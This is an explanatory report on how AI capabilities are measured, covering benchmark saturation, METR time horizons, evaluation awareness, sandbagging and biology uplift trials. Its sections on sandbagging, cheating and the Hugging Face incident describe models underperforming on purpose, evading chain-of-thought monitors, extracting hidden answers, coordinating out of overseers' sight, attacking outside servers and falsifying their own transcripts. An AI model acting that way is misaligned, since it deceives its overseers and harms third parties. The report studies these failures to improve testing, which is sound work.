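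Anthropic has since shifted its attention from fixed benchmarks to real software, and for automated AI research it relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. The security company Armadin had already given up on public hacking benchmarks, which it considered "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Its co-founder David Slater says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks, with help from extra training and human experts. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but Anthropic's results suggest the same.

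### METR's longer and longer tasks

METR tries to measure progress on a scale with no obvious top by using time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI's hacking horizons use an 80% success rate, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. METR's calculation closely resembles the item-response formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A model's horizon is the point where its ability equals the difficulty. To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails.

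METR introduced a suite of 170 software engineering and research tasks in early 2025. Most took human contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The tasks were long enough to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour, but were much less adequate for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was just under 5 hours, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to about 21.

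In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed to roughly 3 to 12 hours. Even so, METR said the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

Replacing the tasks also changed the results for older models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. A test with new tasks can measure stronger models, but people have to work out how much of any change in results comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

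METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used a new suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The researchers found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling every 7 months, or a little more than threefold a year.

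These abilities are also getting harder to measure, as stated in the update's full title. Human performance is becoming a less useful comparison because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Once a model does better than everyone who tried a task, those people's times can't show how much better it is.

People still have a clearer advantage on work that takes judgment, but such work is hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models graded the arguments less well than humans did. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude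 Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." These accounts don't fully agree, but both suggest that the best models are close to the standard and not far above it. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

Even for checkable tasks, the time people need is an uneven measure of AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

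The human times are uncertain too. METR bases them on people's successful attempts where it has any, and on estimates where it doesn't. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, that could affect the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

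So the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. That's awkward for a developer, because a capability threshold is about the level one model has reached.

### Why harder tests are expensive

Most of these measurements depend on people doing the tasks first. Another LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. Tasks ten times as long would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work, and cost $10 million at the same hourly rate.

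Even a well-funded attempt to time people on a very hard task may not produce a usable measurement, because few people have the right skills and some of those who try will fail. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. Estimating saves a lot of work, but it means the difficulty of the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, is partly guesswork.

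Computing costs also grow. At the rate AISI paid for its hacking runs, an attempt that uses a billion tokens would cost about $200. Trying 50 such tasks ten times each would cost about $100,000 for each new model.

Some hacking tests need software flaws that nobody has published, which criminals and governments also want. Published flaws wouldn't work, because a model may have read about them in training or could look them up. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations for others, describes a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that building the test responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North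 Korean governments bid up the prices. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If the testers then reported a flaw to the software's maker, as they presumably should, it would soon become public and they would have to replace it in the test.

One frontier AI company wasn't worried, according to Canal. It suggested that its model could simply search for new flaws on the open internet.

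### Could testers just write harder tests?

There is a good case that saturation is only a shortage of questions of the right difficulty. Tests don't mathematically have to run out if testers can supply such questions, and a hundred of them can be as informative as thousands of others. Even the LessWrong post with the million-dollar estimate includes harder benchmarks as part of the solution.

Testers can also use their existing questions more efficiently through adaptive testing, as some university entrance exams do. Each answer determines how hard the next question will be, so nobody wastes time on questions that are far too easy. This would cut the cost of testing models of very different abilities. But an adaptive test is limited to the questions in its pool, and it stops being informative once a model can answer the hardest ones.

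In June 2026 Irregular released a new benchmark that tests whether models can carry out steps in a real attack, such as running their own commands on someone else's computer. Other companies have been developing similar tests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, rotating hidden questions and deciding in advance when to retire a test.

Real software offers an even larger supply of test problems. It contains flaws that nobody has found, and testers don't need to time a human finding them. A success is easy to interpret because the attack works, but a failure could mean either that the model is too weak or that the software contains no flaw anyone could reasonably find. Tests on real software are therefore much better for showing that a model has a capability than for ruling it out.

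It would help a great deal if AI models could write the tests themselves. METR's results on evaluation design suggest that models can't yet do this well enough to replace human designers, although they are improving.

The main problem is how quickly models outgrow the tests. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Cybench came out in 2024, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had a perfect score on Anthropic's version of it. By then the same model had also reached 83% on CyberGym, which came out in 2025. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026 and had moved to a harder suite by November.

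METR's trend gives a rough idea of how long new tasks will last. If horizons grow tenfold each year, making tasks ten times longer keeps a test useful for about one extra year. At the older rate of a doubling every 7 months, it would have bought nearly two. And if the cost of timing people rises with the length of the task, keeping up means spending about ten times as much each year for the same number of tasks. Testers can escape some of this by finding tasks that are hard without being long, or by measuring difficulty from the models' own results instead of from human times. (Item response theory allows that, but the resulting scale only ranks models against one another and doesn't show what any of them could do in human terms.)

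Harder tests can therefore let developers keep measuring capabilities for some time, particularly in hacking, where a computer can check the answer. They are less likely to restore the inability argument, because a developer can only argue that a model is below a threshold if a sufficiently hard test exists by the time the model is ready. A 320-hour task takes one person eight working weeks, and at the current pace horizons grow by over 40% in that time. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks to study a model before its release.

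## Can a model that recognises a test be measured?

Harder tests help only if a model's score reflects what it can do. Evaluation awareness, sandbagging and cheating can each distort that score in a different way.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, affects a score only if the model acts differently because of it. In a test of propensity, the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it takes the scenario for a simulation in which nothing has consequences.

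Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less capable than it is. It directly threatens the inability argument because a dangerous model that sandbags can score as low as a harmless one.

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable, for example when it finds a file containing the answer instead of solving the problem. But if testers notice and mark the attempt as a failure, the score may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve the problem honestly.

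### How often models recognize tests

The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read a model's chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20% to 80% during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and treats such counts as minimums, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

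Later that year, Anthropic decided for this reason not to publish full results from one set of tests, which put models in staged situations meant to tempt them into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that these situations looked like tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior to represent what it would do in a real emergency. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on the model.

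Counting a model's remarks about being tested can also mislead. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic thought this came mostly from more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased its refusals. Anthropic therefore also examined the model's internal activity. It found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of such findings. For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more open remarks about testing than for earlier models.

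Li and colleagues instead measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. They questioned 12 models about 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, asking, for example, whether a transcript's purpose was to get a useful answer or to assess the model. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

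The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, the form that most hacking and autonomy tests take.

These scores depend on which real transcripts researchers choose. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. A high score shows only that a model can recognize tests when asked, so Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper bound on how often the model would recognize them unprompted. That bound assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

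It is harder to find out whether recognition changes what a model does. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model mentioned testing less often in the runs where it acted deceptively. Apollo first read this as a sign that the model behaved better when it suspected a test, but later withdrew that reading in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, saying the correlation wasn't clear evidence.

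Experiments that suppress a model's recognition of a test give better evidence. Researchers identify the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, weaken it, and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several such experiments from 2025 and 2026, including Anthropic's own, in which safety-relevant behavior changed, so some of the behavior in those tests depended on the model recognizing them. Outside testers usually can't repeat this on the leading closed models because they don't have access to the models' internal activity. The experiments also studied how models behave rather than what they can do, so they don't show whether a model would use the same recognition to hide a dangerous skill.

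### Underperforming on purpose

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on harmless ones, and both models managed it. This was evidence that models can hide a skill when told to, but it gave little indication of whether they would do so unasked.

METR looked for signs of sandbagging when it assessed GPT-5 over three weeks in 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, which it considered far too short for GPT-5 to speed up AI researchers' work tenfold or to keep itself running outside human control. But a more capable model could have produced the same figure by deliberately underperforming.

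METR therefore read the model's reasoning. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-5. People who read some of the runs found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the test. It once correctly named the METR task it was working on, but it guessed wrong in other runs.

METR also asked OpenAI for assurances about matters that outsiders couldn't observe. OpenAI said that:

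- it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the abilities METR measured were in line with the computing power used in training, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed;
- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

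METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its capabilities. This conclusion is stronger evidence than a low score alone, but it depends on several things that METR couldn't fully check.

One question is whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Experiments described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) provide some evidence that it does. Models received clues to problems they couldn't otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. Elaborate deception should also leave traces, though monitoring was less reliable for simpler reasoning.

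The monitor also has to detect the traces that sandbagging leaves in a model's reasoning. In its follow-up assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR used a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Its misses probably aren't independent, because a model whose reasoning looks innocent in one run is likely to look innocent in the next. The chance that the monitor would miss such traces in all three of three separate runs is therefore probably higher than the figure of about 1% that independent misses would give.

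The method also depends on OpenAI's assurances. METR said in the follow-up that it had assumed these were true without independently verifying them. It found no evidence of sandbagging in the 81 transcripts it examined, but said it had no great way to rule sandbagging out.

Another reason METR doubted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had sabotaged the tests was that the model was too unreliable on long tasks to do anything so sophisticated. Like the other arguments from inability, this one weakens as models improve.

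Models' written reasoning has already become weaker evidence. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection. This doesn't mean Astra sandbags unprompted, but a clean set of its transcripts is less reassuring than one from GPT-5.

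### When cheating decides the score

METR (2026) ran into the opposite problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could have treated the cheating in three ways, which gave very different time horizons:

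| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the affected attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work.

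Seven months earlier, cheating had affected METR's estimate much less. METR found cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting those runs as successes raised the estimated horizon by about 40%. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes raised its estimated horizon at least 24-fold.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on its own test. How much a model cheats may also depend partly on how testers word the instructions, so it is hard to treat its cheating rate as a fixed property.

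### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, cheating on a test led to a real attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a very difficult capture-the-flag benchmark. Each agent was a separate run of a model with its own task. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

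Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' later discussions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on such tasks rarely gave up and instead tried increasingly risky approaches.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But the agents found a way to leave messages in a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

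Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it, and then for more information about how it worked.

That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 11, agents gained control of some of its servers by using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and a few refused to join. The attacking agents obtained more credentials and a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

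OpenAI didn't discover the activity until July 19, after agents had also broken into part of its own research infrastructure. The next day, it connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face. In its first public account, OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information, possibly including solutions, that would help them cheat. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

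METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the reading, and they couldn't run the main model themselves. But they examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

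The scorer didn't perform the check that the agents were trying to get around. It would have accepted the flags they already had. They could therefore have received high scores without solving the tasks, and attacking Hugging Face gained them nothing. ExploitGym's scores also gave no sign that the models could cooperate in a real attack on another company.

Transcripts can become unreliable too. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. All the cases it found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out having missed larger ones. The agents apparently didn't try to alter their written reasoning, so investigators had a better record of the agents' motives.

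### When the test causes the harm

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need, so it had left off many of the protections it uses for the public versions. It also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

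The conditions that make a capability test informative, such as few restrictions and plenty of computing power, also make it more dangerous. Testers can reduce the danger by isolating the model better and watching it more closely, but restoring all the safeguards would change what they are measuring.

Other organizations had similar accidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems outside the company. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search missed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in another company's test environment had given the models internet access in the first three cases. AISI reported a separate incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a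 test that deliberately included internet access.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in a post that Axios quoted that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." If a model can cause harm during internal tests, a test just before release comes too late to prevent it. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

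### What testers can still find out

Models aren't always good at gaming tests. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model tried to tailor its behavior to the evaluation but completely misjudged what the test was measuring in about 70% of samples. Monitoring might have stopped the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the agents' reasoning and found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

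Testers can try to train sandbagging away by rewarding a model for succeeding at the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep holding back. METR expected to need more of this training as models approached dangerous levels of ability. But Redwood Research has argued that the training may fail when testers have only a few tasks to train on.

Developers may also be able to reduce cheating and other unwanted behavior. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

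But a result like Astra's is hard to interpret. In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehavior partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it and would probably have caught something worse. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra could be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

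Sandbagging is a much smaller problem when the threat is a person misusing the model. A model that hides its knowledge of viruses from everyone hides it from terrorists too, unless they find a way to draw it out. Unless someone tampers with the model, sandbagging would make such a test misleading only if the model could tell terrorists from testers and helped only the terrorists. Tests for automated AI research or loss of control don't have this advantage, because the model itself may be the threat.

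For its misuse tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. Apollo Research found that this version acted covertly about 28% of the time in tests designed to provoke deception, compared with about 2.5% for ordinary GPT-5. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate honestly with its testers, though these results aren't evidence that the helpful-only version held back on biology questions.

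## Do high scores mean real danger?

Weak elicitation and sandbagging can make a dangerous model look harmless. A test can also overstate the danger, since a model may answer questions about a task very well and still be little help to someone trying to do it. This is a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the conditions of the test.

Biology has the best evidence because researchers have compared models and people in three different settings. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices working on biology problems at a computer with and without models. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site, made the same comparison in a physical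 laboratory, in the eight-week trial of 153 people.

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | OpenAI's o3 against expert virologists | 43.8% against 22.1% correct |
| Biology problems at a computer | Novices with models against novices without | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Work in a laboratory | Novices with models against novices without | 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 finished |

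These figures come mainly from models released in the first half of 2025, and o3 was among them every time. Improvements in the models therefore can't explain why the results look so different.

### Answering a virologist's questions

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people and models can troubleshoot experiments with viruses. A typical question requires them to pick out every true statement from a list. A blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements, and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. That helps explain why expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, and OpenAI and Google have since reported that newer models also score far higher than the virologists.

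This was worrying because a beginner would normally need an experienced colleague's help with troubleshooting. But whoever wrote the question had already done part of the troubleshooting by noticing that something was wrong, deciding which details mattered and describing them in technical language. A novice may not realize that an experiment is failing until weeks later. The score shows that the model has knowledge an expert could use, but it is much weaker evidence that a beginner could get at it.

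### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested this with people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, worked through written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer computing task each, either with models or with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

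Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight benchmarks had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used dangerously, despite the models' safeguards.

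However, the models often did better alone than novices did using them. In those cases, the novices must have asked the wrong things or failed to recognize a good answer. So even at a computer, with no equipment to handle, they didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability.

The study was also smaller than it looks, because six of the eight benchmarks depended on the same ten people. Some participants already had experience evaluating or prompting models, all of them knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two public benchmarks posted online. These problems seem unlikely to account for a fourfold difference, but they make its exact size uncertain.

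### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial had five tasks: measuring out liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. To succeed on the trial's main measure, a participant had to complete the middle three. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. One group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from, and the researchers chose the main measure before the trial began.

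Only nine people succeeded, four with models and five without. The risk ratio, which is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, was:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 5.2% / 6.6% = 0.79

Taken alone, that number suggests that models made people slightly less likely to succeed. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and any true ratio in that range would be reasonably compatible with the data, including 1, which would mean that models made no difference. If the success rate without models is really 6.6%, a ratio of 0.24 would mean that models cut it to less than 2%, and a ratio of 2.62 that they raise it to about 17%.

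The interval is so wide because so few people finished. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial couldn't exclude a relative effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. The researchers later calculated that, at the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

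The trial is better evidence of how hard the work was than of whether models helped. Of the 77 people who had a model, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the success rate. Most novices in these conditions would have failed with or without a model.

### Did the models help at all?

The secondary results suggest that the models helped a little. The benefit was clearest in growing cells, where 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it met the standard among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of whom succeeded with models and 63% without. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

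To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with AI access was ahead on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. But the researchers turned to the pooled analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the main one, and they measured so many outcomes that one or two would probably favor the models by chance. The fourfold improvement in the computer study is outside the pooled range, so the benefit at a computer probably didn't carry over fully to the laboratory. That comparison is loose, because one figure counts correct answers and the other counts finished laboratory tasks.

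One reason it didn't may be that participants got stuck at different steps. Most participants with models could grow cells, but only a few completed the whole sequence. Help with an early step barely raises the final success rate if nearly everyone fails at a later one.

### Benchmarks that exaggerate, or a trial that missed the danger?

Some people will conclude that biology benchmarks greatly overstate the danger from novices, and the participants' experience supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Over the eight weeks, people who used models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

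Using a model more heavily didn't predict success at growing cells either. If the models had supplied what novices lacked, the people who asked most would probably have done best, although people may also ask more when they are struggling.

A real attacker would face further obstacles. The trial provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and it simplified some of the work. Participants also did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from beginning to end. So even the nine who succeeded didn't show that they could have set up a laboratory and completed a whole project unaided.

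The other interpretation is that the trial was too small, used old models and tested the wrong people. It was certainly too small to settle the main question. It was also out of date when published. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had already released the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed in April. If a trial takes two months to run and six more to publish, developers will nearly always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear.

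The kinds of errors the models made strengthen this objection. Assembling DNA required participants to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are largely errors of analysis and design, which a better model could fix at a computer. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools specialized for biology make far fewer of them. Growing cells is supposed to depend on skills that people learn by working beside an expert, yet more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Hands-on skill may therefore be less of a barrier than people assumed, at least for growing cells.

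The participants' lack of experience also matters. They were mostly undergraduates, their chatbot training lasted only four hours, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Someone with a year or two of laboratory work would know what to ask and would spot a bad answer sooner. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview included a planning exercise for biologists with PhD-level training, who scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders judged none of their plans fully workable. But that exercise was done on paper. The published laboratory trials have used novices, and all except the one with the undergraduates have had about ten participants or fewer.

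The trial's rules also restricted participants in ways that wouldn't apply to an attacker. Participants couldn't study the subject at home, ask a friend or post a question on a forum. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but it is poor evidence about trained biologists or about beginners using a model from late 2026. The benchmarks show that the models had a great deal of relevant knowledge in 2025. Novices lacked a reliable way to use it, and that could change as models get better at guiding people and people get more practice with models. Repeating the trial with current models and participants who have some training would show how much has changed, but it would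 take as much work as the first trial.

### Benchmark tasks and everyday research

The same question arises for automated AI research, although a model can do this work without human hands. METR introduced its time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) partly because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for the real world, and human working time seemed easier to interpret. The resulting graph became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

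But METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are fairly similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, as a person would. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

Even within AI research, benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose results a computer can check. These tasks are also the easiest to train on with reinforcement learning, because developers know when to reward the model. Benchmarks therefore tend to test what models have practiced most. Skills such as choosing a research direction are harder to train and test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America quotes on METR's latest results, wasn't surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks.

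In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the success rates in the first two rows below. The horizons in the last two rows are rough calculations from those rates. They use the same kind of curve that METR fits to its own results and take the middle of each band as the task length.

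| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours, completed without human help | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours, completed without human help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

METR estimated that the best public models in November had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, about twelve times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours. Errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people might shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons, which would widen the gap.

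### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks that figures like these discredit the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he had already questioned the idea that AI would rapidly improve itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google.

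For the comparison, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into estimated METR horizons. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people, were further off, at 111 and 114 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

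He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data at the time. But he argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that people should now give more weight to how models perform at real work.

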